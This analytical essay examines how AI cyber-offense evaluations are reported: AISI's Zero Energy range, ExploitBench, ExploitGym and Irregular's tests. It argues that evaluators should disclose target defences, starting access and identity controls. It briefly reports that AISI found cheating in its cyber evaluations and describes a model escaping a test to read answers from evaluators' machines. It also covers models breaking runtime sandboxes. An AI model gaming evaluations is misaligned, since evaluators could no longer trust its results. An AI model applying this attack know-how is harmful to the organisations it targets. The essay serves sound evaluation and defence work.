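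The models still had no passwords, so they had to break into the internal services once they could reach them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It probably ran on the same misconfigured network, and if so, the error alone did not make the range easy. But the test no longer measured whether a model could cross the perimeter.

The error also makes AISI's surprise harder to interpret. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The prediction was presumably about the network AISI thought it had built, but the models solved an easier one, so it is hard to tell how far off the forecast was. It may still have been badly wrong, because the models might have passed the stage they skipped anyway.

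Several reviews had missed the problem. Diario TI, relying on another website's summary, reports that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the objective. AISI's own review missed the router error. A design review examines what the network is supposed to do, but this fault was in the settings of a running router. The phrase "no known attack path" therefore means only that the reviewers had found none before the test, and the models went on to find at least one.

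Evaluators should describe the configuration that was actually running, which may differ from the one they planned. AISI reported what the router had allowed, how this changed the models' starting position and what it intended to do about it. If it had published only its plan, readers would have believed that the models broke in from outside.

It is not always clear whether an unexpected route spoils a test. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Spoofing an address is an ordinary hacking technique, and real companies misconfigure routers too, so using the flaw need not count as cheating. Breaking out of the simulated company and reading the answer from the evaluators' own computers would count. The model would get the same hash either way, so a report has to explain the route as well as the outcome.

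Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results would give a rough estimate of how much the perimeter contributes. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs from inside and 6 of 12 from outside, its estimated chance of getting in, *p*, would be about one half. But with only 12 runs from outside, the true figure could be between about 21% and 79%.

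### Other gaps in Zero Energy

The other differences between Zero Energy and a real company do not all favour the attacker.

The models' clearest advantage was that the range had no security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given such a team plenty of time to act on anything it noticed. According to Diario TI, the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. The test does not show whether the models could have avoided detection if they had tried.

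The effect of turning off Credential Guard is harder to judge. Credential Guard belongs to a group of Windows features called virtualisation-based security. AISI disabled the whole group because it did not work well with nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Turning off Credential Guard could have mattered because the objective was a password hash, one of the secrets it protects in memory.

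However, Credential Guard does not protect the account database on domain controllers. If the models took the Administrator's hash from that database, the absence of Credential Guard made no difference to the last step, though it may have made earlier steps easier. If they took the hash from the memory of a machine where the Administrator had logged in, Credential Guard might have stopped them. A list of missing controls is much more useful when the evaluators also describe which route each successful run took.

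Zero Energy's software updates dated from before September 2026. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the systems were more than two months behind. The missing updates would have helped a model that exploited a flaw they fixed, but not one that relied on a new flaw or a configuration mistake. Many companies fall at least as far behind, so the range is still realistic, though less like a well-run network.

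Some gaps in the simulation probably made the models' task harder. Zero Energy had no real users who could be phished, reuse passwords or leave sessions open. It also lacked the old systems that most companies accumulate, which are often easy to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI thought better agent software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on its results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

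The lack of a cloud identity provider could have made the attack easier or harder. Such a provider checks logins to many services over the internet. It can require a second factor or block a login from an unfamiliar device, and the models faced no barrier of that kind. But it also creates a login page that anyone can reach, and Zero Energy had no such target. AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. The result therefore provides little direct evidence about companies whose staff log in mainly through the cloud.

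The objective was also narrow, since the models could stop as soon as they had the hash. A real intruder would want to copy the research, encrypt the machines for ransom or stay in the network unnoticed. Administrative control makes all of these easier, but each gives defenders another chance to detect the intruder.

AISI called its findings a floor for the models' abilities, and the reasons above support this on budget, tools and human help. But even if the test understates the models' skill, it could overstate how often they would succeed against a company that has the defences missing from the test.

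The safeguards on the public versions of the models, which AISI had switched off, may not protect people for long. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, and AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the capability shown on Zero Energy.

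### From broad warnings to individual controls

AISI warned in April that its ranges lacked defensive tooling, which gave readers reason to be cautious but little help in working out which organisations the result applied to. The December disclosures make this much easier. A company can compare its network with Zero Energy and see, for example, that it has a cloud identity provider and an alert team that the range lacked, or that it has no separate workstation for its administrators.

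The comparison is still incomplete without the mode and settings of each control. Help Net Security does not say whether the endpoint protection blocked activity or only raised alerts, or whether single sign-on required more than a password. Its list of protections is partial, so a control missing from it may still appear in AISI's technical report. The table therefore marks such points as "unclear" and uses "not given" only for information missing from the April post.

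| | The Last Ones, in AISI's April post | Zero Energy, in the December disclosures and Help Net Security's account |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Stated: inside the network. Not given: any credentials the model held | Stated: a Kali machine, no domain credentials, and extra access to internal systems through the router error |
| Identity controls | Not given | Stated: three forests, single sign-on, an administration workstation, Credential Guard off, no cloud identity provider. Unclear: MFA and account lockout |
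| Perimeter controls | Not given | Stated: protected internal services, and a router that accepted spoofed connections. Unclear: the firewall rules between zones |
| Bot controls | Not given | Unclear: rate limits on logins and any other checks on automated activity |
| Endpoint protection | Stated: no defensive tooling | Stated: automated protection on. Unclear: whether it could block or only raise alerts |
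| Response | Stated: no active defenders and no penalty for alerts | Stated: no security operations centre and no human or AI response |

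## What do developers' system cards and their outside testers disclose?

In AISI's tests, a model attacks a whole network, whereas developers' system cards rely more on tests in which it attacks a single program, such as a browser's JavaScript engine or an operating system's kernel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report scores on some of the same tests, but the scores are hard to compare because they depend on how the evaluators built and protected the target program, which the developers describe in varying detail.

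### What a software test needs to describe

Multi-factor authentication, firewalls and login limits hardly matter in these tests, because the model usually has its own copy of the program and can feed it any input. The usual goal is code execution, which means making the program run instructions the attacker chooses. The difficulty depends on how the program was built, the protections inside it, the sandboxes around it and what the testers give the model at the start.

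A debug build of a program contains extra checks that help programmers find mistakes, while a release build, which users get, leaves most of them out. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the example input crashed only the debug build. It caused a harmless error in the release build, so GPT-5.4 had to find another way to trigger the flaw before it could use it. Removing a check can also make a test more realistic. The same researchers rebuilt many programs without sanitizers, which are testing tools that stop a program at its first memory error and are rarely included in released software.

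The software version matters because each release fixes some flaws. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test against the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. The model achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts, and almost every successful run used the same two flaws. With those flaws removed, the rate fell to 4.4%, though the model still made partial progress in most attempts. Removing the two flaws therefore reduced Mythos Preview's full successes by a larger share than turning on the standard protections did in *ExploitGym*.

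Those protections differ by type of target. For ordinary programs, *ExploitGym* lets evaluators switch on address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts code and data at unpredictable addresses, and stack canaries, secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten part of the memory. For V8, the options are ASLR and the heap sandbox, which confines the damage when an attacker corrupts the engine's memory. For the Linux kernel, they are address randomisation and user namespaces. User namespaces let ordinary programs gain extra powers inside the kernel, so allowing them exposes more of the kernel to attack. A report that says only "all settings on" would leave readers unsure whether the user namespace setting helped the attacker or the defender.

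"Sandbox" is an even less reliable word. V8's heap sandbox is inside the JavaScript engine. The browser's process sandbox limits what a hijacked part of the browser can do to the rest of the computer. Evaluators also run the whole test in their own sandbox to keep the model off the internet. A statement that a model "escaped the sandbox" could refer to any of these, with very different consequences.

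The information given to the model corresponds to the starting position in a network test. In *ExploitBench*, a test of attacks on V8, the model gets the patch that fixed the flaw but no input that triggers it. In *ExploitGym*, it gets the triggering input but, by default, no patch.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its target most clearly in the case of *ExploitBench*. For that work, Lee and Brumley (2026) collected 41 known V8 flaws and defined 16 steps towards a full attack, from reaching the faulty code to code execution. Their targets are release builds with the standard protections on. They argue that evaluations that switch these off "change the capability being measured".

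OpenAI states that its setup keeps "ordinary release-build hardening where supported by the pinned V8 revision" but is "not a full Chrome renderer or production browser deployment". Together, these statements imply that the engine's own protections were on and that a successful attack would not be enough to take over a computer through Chrome. OpenAI's wording is more careful than that of Lee and Brumley, who describe the target as being "in the same configuration as found in real life". Their description is fair for the engine, but Chrome normally runs the engine inside a process sandbox.

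Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Months earlier, Lee and Brumley had found that Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the best of eight public models did so on one.

OpenAI also discloses that Astra had five attempts at each flaw and received full credit if one succeeded. A model that succeeded in only 60% of its attempts would still get a perfect score about two times in three. The 100% score therefore shows that Astra can exploit all of these flaws, but it could still fail in many of its attempts.

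OpenAI suspects that the score is also too high because Astra may have seen some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI says there are 20 of these flaws, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39% on them, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination alone, because the scoring seems to differ. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score can't be the share of flaws that Astra exploited at least once.

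OpenAI's account of *ExploitGym* is about as long, but leaves out whether protections such as ASLR, stack canaries and the heap sandbox were on. The card gives the number of challenges (869 in the updated version that OpenAI used), what the model received, the lack of internet access and the rule for judging success. Because this account comes shortly after the one for *ExploitBench*, a reader could easily assume that the same hardening applied to both.

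OpenAI's card does not report whether the protections were on, but they were probably off. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with them off, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes standard protections as disabled in *ExploitGym* and enabled in *ExploitBench*. A reader who had only the card and guessed wrong would badly misread the result.

Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, is even harder to interpret. Its 22 challenges are based on runtimes (programs that run other programs' code), parsers that read files, and egress proxies, which control what traffic can leave a network.

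| Target | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| File parsers | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Egress proxies | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

An egress proxy is a perimeter control, so Astra's success against one of the three is a rare published result for an AI model attacking such a control directly. However, OpenAI doesn't describe the rules the proxy enforced or the protections in its build. It doesn't name any of the affected software, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown and the maintainers are still being notified.

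OpenAI explains that containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround these runtimes in its own systems, and that the test is meant to show where the innermost layer needs strengthening. Astra's 10 successes are therefore evidence about that layer, and don't show that the model could get out of OpenAI's systems.

### Irregular's tests of real software

Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for their developers, reports its tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In its FrontierCyber suite, models attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

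| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but the page does not define "fully hardened". The term might mean the Elite challenges, or targets with particular protections at any level of difficulty. The difficulty ratings don't help settle this, because they predicted the models' results poorly. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

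Astra's successes make the term "fully hardened" harder to interpret. On a modern phone with current updates, Astra found a way for an app that could only read text messages to change or delete them. Either such a phone does not count as fully hardened, or this attack was too limited to count as a success against one. OpenAI writes in the same card that Astra broke into a "hardened" operating-system kernel in a separate test by OpenAI's own experts, so the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

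If "fully hardened" means the Elite challenges, another reason for caution is that there were only seven of them, according to OpenAI's card. A model with a one in three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time, so the model's success rate on similar targets could still be fairly high.

Irregular's note on a browser attack is much more useful, because Irregular identifies the missing control and explains how its absence limits the result. Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to execute code. Irregular says it had disabled the browser's content sandbox, the process sandbox around web pages, and that the flaw alone "would not produce a complete browser compromise under ordinary configurations". An attacker would also need a way out of that sandbox. The disclosure takes two sentences and doesn't reveal which browser was affected.

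The table below compares that attack with the two benchmarks that include V8. Code execution in a JavaScript engine means something different in each.

| Test | Protections inside the engine | Browser's process sandbox | What the model was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExploitBench* | On | Not part of the target | Source code, a description of the flaw and its patch |
| *ExploitGym*, main runs | Off | Off | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it |
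| FrontierCyber browser attack | Not stated | Off | A goal, with no planted flaw |

OpenAI's card leaves out Irregular's note about the disabled sandbox. Its summary says only that Astra's successful attacks included previously unknown flaws "affecting browsers, mobile phones, and cloud databases". The card does give the number of Elite challenges and says that the tests ran without public internet access, two details missing from Irregular's page. Neither account of these tests explains which of OpenAI's safeguards were on the model.

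### Irregular's network scenarios and evasion tests

CyScenarioBench resembles AISI's cyber ranges more closely. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes scenarios with login portals, security controls and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Some also include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, while AISI's Zero Energy had no simulated employees. Based on this description, CyScenarioBench is one of the few tests in which a model might have to get past people and identity controls as well as software.

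However, Irregular doesn't list the controls. The "authentication portals" might require MFA or only a password. Monitoring that "responds" might cut off the attacker's connection or only write a log entry. The environments also contain deliberate misconfigurations and old systems, so some controls may have intentional gaps. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training, and describes the page as a working draft. It could still publish the type and mode of each control without revealing the route through a scenario.

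Irregular's Atomic Challenges is a suite of 22 short tasks in three areas: network attacks, the exploitation of software flaws, and evasion. Astra succeeded every time in the first two. Evasion was the only area where it barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding in 52% of attempts compared with 51%. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, so the two it never solved must both have been evasion tasks.

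This result is more relevant to defended companies than most of the others, because active defenders can respond to an attacker they notice. It suggests that Astra became much better at breaking into systems but no better at hiding. But neither Irregular nor OpenAI explains what Astra had to evade. Getting a malicious file past antivirus software is a different task from working unnoticed for 15 hours in a network that a security team is watching. Readers can't apply the 52% figure to either task without knowing which security products were running, whether they could block anything and whether detection ended the attempt.

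### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports outside cyber tests by Irregular only. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 card, published in November, has results from both Irregular and AISI. AISI's involvement increased disclosure, because its own report on Zero Energy describes the target's controls in far more detail than OpenAI or Irregular had given for any network test.

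The two testers' results are hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz writes that Irregular's results show no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra did. Perhaps the newer model is faster but can't solve harder problems, which would fit both findings because GPT-6 Astra also completed Zero Energy every time. Or some of Irregular's targets may have defences that stop both models, while Zero Energy had no defenders. A list of the controls in Irregular's tests would help show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz found the card's cyber tests hard to interpret and judged GPT-6.2 Astra moderately more capable.

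### Anthropic's and Google's cards

According to the *Section 3* summary in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, outside range tests showed that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, described as having "no active defenses, minimal monitoring, slow response". The summary also lists weaknesses that one tester had built into its ranges: outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. These details limit the conclusion and help readers judge roughly which companies should worry.

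The summary also reports that Mythos Preview could not complete a range built around industrial systems and found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox with current patches. These failures are helpful because they show where the model stopped succeeding. But "minimal monitoring" doesn't specify what the monitoring covered or whether it could block anything, and "weak security" could describe a network with no MFA or one with MFA on everything except an old server.

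Anthropic's tests have since become more like those its competitors use. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on *ExploitBench*, *ExploitGym* and CyScenarioBench, two tests of its own, and range tests by AISI. In a later card, Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. A comparison between two models from one developer can be sound even if the reader knows little about the targets, as long as the developer used the same settings for both.

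In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz notes that November's Claude Mythos 5.2 came close to saturating *ExploitBench* and solved 341 of the 869 *ExploitGym* challenges. He adds that some of the challenges are impossible, so a score of 100% isn't achievable. His commentary doesn't mention the protections on the targets.

Google published far more material for Gemini 4 Argon, in a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that the "unmitigated model" was approaching its first threshold for help with cyberattacks. He complains that for many of the report's scores, on cyber and other subjects, he had "no way to tell what they meant".

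The term "unmitigated" is ambiguous. Google uses it to mean that the model's safeguards are off, but in software security "mitigations" usually means protections such as ASLR, and Wang and colleagues use the word that way. "We ran *ExploitGym* without mitigations" could therefore mean that the model's safeguards were off, the target's protections were off, or both.

The same problem affects the results for Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable Google model released to selected users in October. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on *ExploitGym* and that the evaluations ran "without guardrails". In context, this almost certainly refers to safeguards on the model. The article doesn't say whether the target programs had their protections on, and a reader could easily take "without guardrails" to mean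 that they were off.

### Comparing two developers

*ExploitGym* seems to offer the easiest comparison because all three developers have scores on it. The figures below for Carbon and Mythos 5.2 come from Help Net Security and Mowshowitz, and the rest come from noze.

| Model | Developer | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 39.2% |
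| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 22.0% |

The most important omission is whether protections were on, which each card could state in one sentence. Astra leads Mythos 5.2 by about three percentage points, whereas turning the protections on cut Mythos Preview's successes by 71%. If one developer had left them on and another had not, the ranking would reflect the settings more than the models. All three probably left them off. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% of the original challenges could be solved with protections off. Carbon's score is already close to that range.

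Testers also differ in how much effort they allow a model. Mythos Preview solved more challenges when Wang and colleagues raised their time limit from two hours to six. OpenAI set no time limit but capped the number of tokens. Without knowing Google's and Anthropic's limits, a reader can't tell how much of a gap between two models' scores comes from one having had longer to work.

The definition of success can change the size of a lead. In the original *ExploitGym* results, which count only attacks that used the intended flaw, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 31%. When every successful break-in is counted, its lead was 8%, at 226 to 210. The broader count may be more relevant to someone defending a computer, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, but the stricter count is better for a developer comparing skill on a fixed set of problems.

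OpenAI disclosed that it changed the grading of another shared test, SEC-bench Pro, which measures how well models find flaws in JavaScript engines. It added an AI agent to check the results because it decided that the public grader could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw. It also disclosed that it used the May version of the test, although a later version includes Linux tasks. Astra's score of 85.4%, as given by noze, therefore can't safely be compared with Carbon's 88.2% unless Google used the same version and grader.

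The model's safeguards also make results harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that the Astra results in its announcement come from a special access tier called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stricter cyber safeguards on Fable. A score labelled "Fable 5.1" could come from the model with those safeguards or without them.

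CyScenarioBench allows a better comparison, because Irregular designed the scenarios and works with several developers. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and zero for Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI had to ask Irregular whether the developers' figures were comparable, and Irregular confirmed they were. Epoch AI also had to identify Google's result as a CyScenarioBench score, because Google's report called the test only a "v2" third-party benchmark.

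That confirmation dates from June, before Astra's release. If the scenarios and scoring have stayed the same since then, both models faced the same defences, and Astra's 59% is well ahead of Mythos 5's 36.7%. A company judging its own exposure would still need to know what those defences were.

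## What should a report say about starting access and identity controls?

A report should describe the model's starting access, because that determines how much of the intrusion the model had to carry out itself. It should also specify what the model needed in order to log in. Irregular mentions "authentication portals" in its network scenarios, and AISI's hardest range has single sign-on, but readers can't learn this from either phrase.

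The most detailed guidance on logins comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), and from the UK's NCSC. Both explain how the controls work and how strict they should be, but they wrote for organisations that run real login systems. The recommendation that AI evaluators publish these settings is therefore an inference from the guidance. Two recommendations do come from evaluators. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it, and Irregular advises scoring each step and each skill separately.

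### Starting access

| Field | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Attacker's own machine or company computer, with its tools, user rights and endpoint protection | The model took over an employee's laptop |
| Reachable zones | Zones and services the host could contact when the run began | The model crossed a boundary that it started behind |
| Credentials | Type and rights of every password, key or open session supplied, or "none of any kind" | The model stole or guessed a login that the testers supplied |
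| Documents | Network maps, address lists, source code and hints | The model worked out the layout by itself |
| Internet access | Off, limited to certain sites, or open | The model had the same access to published attacks and leaked passwords as a real intruder |
| Initial access | Measured, assumed by design, or skipped by accident | The model broke in from outside |

"Inside the network" can describe very different starts. In Zero Energy, the models began on a Kali Linux machine full of hacking tools. An intruder who has just phished an employee begins on a company laptop, where endpoint protection may block such tools. But the laptop may hold saved passwords, open sessions, or a secret key, which Temoshok and colleagues allow as a login factor when stored in a computer. Neither start is always easier, because the Kali machine has better tools but the laptop may give access to the employee's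 accounts.

A report should also be precise about credentials. Help Net Security reports that the Zero Energy models had no "domain credentials", which leaves open whether they had a password for something outside the domain, such as a web application. AISI's own phrase, quoted by Mathur, is "no login credentials", which rules out such a password.

Testers can remove much of a task's difficulty by supplying documents. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale, normally from 0 to 10, for rating how hard a simulated attack would be for a human. One part of the scale covers how widely the attacker has to search for information. A task scores 0 on this part if the testers provide the exact address and service to attack. It scores 3 if the attacker must search the files on a compromised machine for stored credentials, and 7 if each discovery opens up new areas to explore, so the attacker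 can't plan the search in advance.

Irregular combines the scores for *n* skills, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, into a score for each step of the attack:

step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + … + e^*c*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

The hardest skill contributes most to the total. Suppose a step scores 5 for reconnaissance, 3 for writing an exploit and 0 for everything else. Its total is ln(e⁵ + e³ − 1), or about 5.1, which Irregular rates "medium". If the testers give the model a document that makes the reconnaissance unnecessary, the total falls to 3.0, which is "easy". Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective, and the scores don't predict a model's success rate. Still, two reports of success on "the same network" could describe tasks of different difficulty if only one model had the document.

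Internet access also affects reconnaissance. Irregular's examples of harder searches include finding a relevant employee through LinkedIn and finding an unlisted website through public certificate records. A model running offline, as in AISI's tests, can't do either unless the testers build copies of those sources into the range.

The last field in the table, initial access, often depends on a person. Irregular's worked example is based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attack begins when a victim opens what looks like an ordinary document. If a test starts after that point, or a script opens the file regardless of how convincing the message is, the model hasn't shown that it can deceive anyone. A report should therefore say whether the model, a script or the testers completed this step. According to Mathur, AISI lists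 initial access among the barriers that a real attacker using these models would still face.

### Codes, push approvals and passkeys

"MFA was enabled" is a poor description of a control because the main kinds fail in different ways.

With one-time codes, the user types a short number from an app or text message after the password. A fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real site. Temoshok and colleagues do not consider such codes phishing-resistant, because typing a code does not tie it to a particular login session. They require time-based codes to change at least every two minutes, but software can relay a code much faster.

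With push approval, the user's phone asks them to confirm a login. An attacker who has the password can keep sending requests until the user approves one to make them stop, which is called authentication fatigue. Temoshok and colleagues therefore no longer accept systems that only ask the user to compare two numbers and approve. The user has to transfer the number, for example by typing what the login screen shows into the phone. This makes accidental approval less likely, but a fake login page can still display the number. NCSC Ireland's *Multi Factor Authentication* lists push approval with and without number matching as separate types, and a test report should distinguish them too.

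Passkeys stop fake pages from relaying a login, because each passkey works only on the genuine site's domain. The NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* concludes that all traditional MFA, including codes and push approvals, is "inherently phishable". It also concludes that passkeys are at least as secure as traditional MFA against every common attack on credentials.

That assessment concerned individuals, and Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC was not yet recommending passkeys for business. Help Net Security reports that by December 2026, the NCSC's advice to organisations after Zero Energy included passkeys where possible and other MFA elsewhere. The NCSC's corporate guidance, as quoted in a Security.NL post, already ranked FIDO2 credentials (which include passkeys) first and codes sent by text, email or phone call last.

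A report should say which kind of MFA was in place. Otherwise, readers may assume that the model beat passkeys when it only had to get past codes. Naming a NIST assurance level is not enough, because at level 2 an organisation must offer a phishing-resistant login, but users may be able to choose a code instead. The report should also list any fallback methods, since an attacker can target the text message if a login accepts either that or a passkey.

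The report should also say which accounts and login routes require MFA. MFA makes initial access harder when it protects a VPN or email login, and later stages harder when it protects an administrator's console. It may not protect a file server that accepts a stolen password hash without requiring a second factor. "MFA for all staff" may also leave out service accounts, which programs use to log in with nobody present to enter a code.

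### Single sign-on, sessions and conditional access

The NCSC advises businesses to use single sign-on wherever possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Backs Passkeys, Hailing a New Era of Sign-in*. Without it, each service has its own login, and an attacker may use the weakest to get in or spread. A report should say which systems rely on the shared identity provider, because "single sign-on was enabled" can suggest that single sign-on protected every system. It should also say whether the provider is in the cloud, so that readers don't apply an on-premises result to cloud logins.

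After a login, the service gives the user's browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. An attacker who copies the cookie may be able to continue the session without a password or second factor. A passkey protects the login but not an ordinary session cookie issued afterwards. Some newer systems tie the session to a key on the user's device, which makes a copied cookie much less useful on another device.

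A maximum session lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen session, so it matters most after initial access, when the attacker is spreading or trying to stay in. Temoshok and colleagues recommend a maximum of 24 hours at assurance level 2 and require a maximum of 12 hours at level 3. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. In an attack of that length, a session stolen just after the user logged in could last the whole run under the 24-hour limit but not under the 12-hour limit. An inactivity timeout would restrict the attacker less, since an AI agent can keep a session active by sending requests.

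Single sign-on complicates these limits because, as Temoshok and colleagues note, the provider and each service manage their sessions separately. When a service's session expires, the provider may be able to renew it without asking the user to log in again. A report that gives only the service's time limit could make a stolen provider session look much less useful than it was.

Conditional access rules can block a login or require another check based on circumstances such as the device or location. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a login from an unexpected place or from a cloud service's internet addresses. Without such rules, an attacker can more easily use stolen credentials from a new machine, both to break in and to move around the network. The report should state what the rules checked and whether a suspicious login led to a block, an extra prompt or just an alert. Otherwise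 readers may credit the model with evading a rule that could never have stopped it.

### Lockout and passwords

Lockout limits online guessing, in which an attacker tries passwords at a real login to gain initial access or, once inside, to take over more accounts. Temoshok and colleagues set an upper limit of 100 consecutive failures for one login method on one account. An attacker who makes 100 different guesses at a fixed six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

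Account lockout limits failed logins on each account separately, so it does much less against an attacker who tries a few common passwords on many accounts. If the limit is above five, an attacker can make five guesses at each of 500 accounts, or 2,500 in total, without locking any of them. Writing only "lockout was enabled" could lead readers to think the network stopped all guessing. A report should include the number of failed attempts allowed and whether anything limited guesses across accounts.

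Lockout also does nothing against offline cracking, in which an attacker who has stolen password hashes tests guesses on another computer, so password strength matters. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 15 characters when a password is the only factor and eight when it is one of several, along with a blocklist of common and previously leaked passwords. They reject rules that require a mixture of character types or routine password changes, so a report that calls a policy "strong" because it has those two rules tells readers little.

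A password policy may not describe the passwords on the network. Organisations check a password against the blocklist when someone sets or changes it, so range designers may have created weak accounts before they switched the policy on. Evaluators should therefore say whether existing passwords met the policy. If the designers planted weak or reused passwords, the report should give their number and type, and say whether successful runs relied on them. Otherwise, readers could mistake a model that found a deliberate gap for one that defeated the policy. Many companies have weak or reused passwords by accident, so a test with planted ones can still be realistic, but planting them changes which companies the result applies to.

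### Administrator accounts and secrets in memory

Separate administrator accounts slow an attacker's spread only if administrators keep them off ordinary computers. If an administrator uses the powerful account to fix a colleague's laptop, an attacker who controls that laptop may be able to steal the login. Zero Energy had a dedicated workstation, but that doesn't show that the network prevented such logins. The report should say whether technical rules blocked them or whether the designers assumed that administrators would avoid them.

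A report should say whether the machines the model could reach were running a feature that protects credentials in memory, such as Credential Guard, which AISI had switched off. It should also say whether anyone with useful access rights had logged in to those machines. Otherwise, readers may assume that switching off the protection exposed valuable credentials, when there may have been none in memory.

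### Controls with nothing to act on

Some controls can be present and correctly configured yet have no effect because the test never creates the situation they are meant for. Memory protection has nothing to protect if no administrator logs in to a machine within the attacker's reach. A location rule has nothing to detect if every login comes from the same range of addresses. A report should mark these controls differently from missing ones, because a missing control gives the attacker an opportunity that does not exist in these cases.

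Adding multi-factor authentication may change little in a network without simulated users, because the main attack it is meant to stop can't happen when nobody is there to type a password into a fake page or approve a prompt. Replacing push approvals with passkeys would probably change even less. Among the threats that Temoshok and colleagues list, phishing, social engineering and authentication fatigue all depend on a user doing something, while online guessing and offline cracking do not.

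MFA can still matter in such a network if the model finds or guesses a password. Push approval may then be stronger than in real life, because there is no tired employee to approve the request. A test without users can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be in a real company. A report could warn readers of both possibilities by stating "MFA enforcing, no users to approve or be deceived."

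Several projects show how evaluators could add users:

- *ACTING* (2026), which describes a platform for cyber ranges, includes simulated users who respond to social engineering according to set profiles, such as basic or advanced IT users. Trainers set the users' roles and a timetable of actions beforehand, and can change their behaviour during the exercise.
- *Chimera* (2025) uses AI agents as employees in a simulated company. An agent playing an honest employee may still cause harm by acting on a phishing email, and permission rules limit what each one can access.
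- In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), AI recipients judge a mixture of eight phishing emails for every 100 legitimate ones. The worse they are at telling the two apart, the more effective the phishing.

Scripted users make runs easier to repeat, but a script may respond the same way to a clumsy message and a convincing one. AI users can judge the message, though they may be more or less gullible than real staff. The gullibility of either kind of user is part of the defensive configuration, and small changes to it can have large effects.

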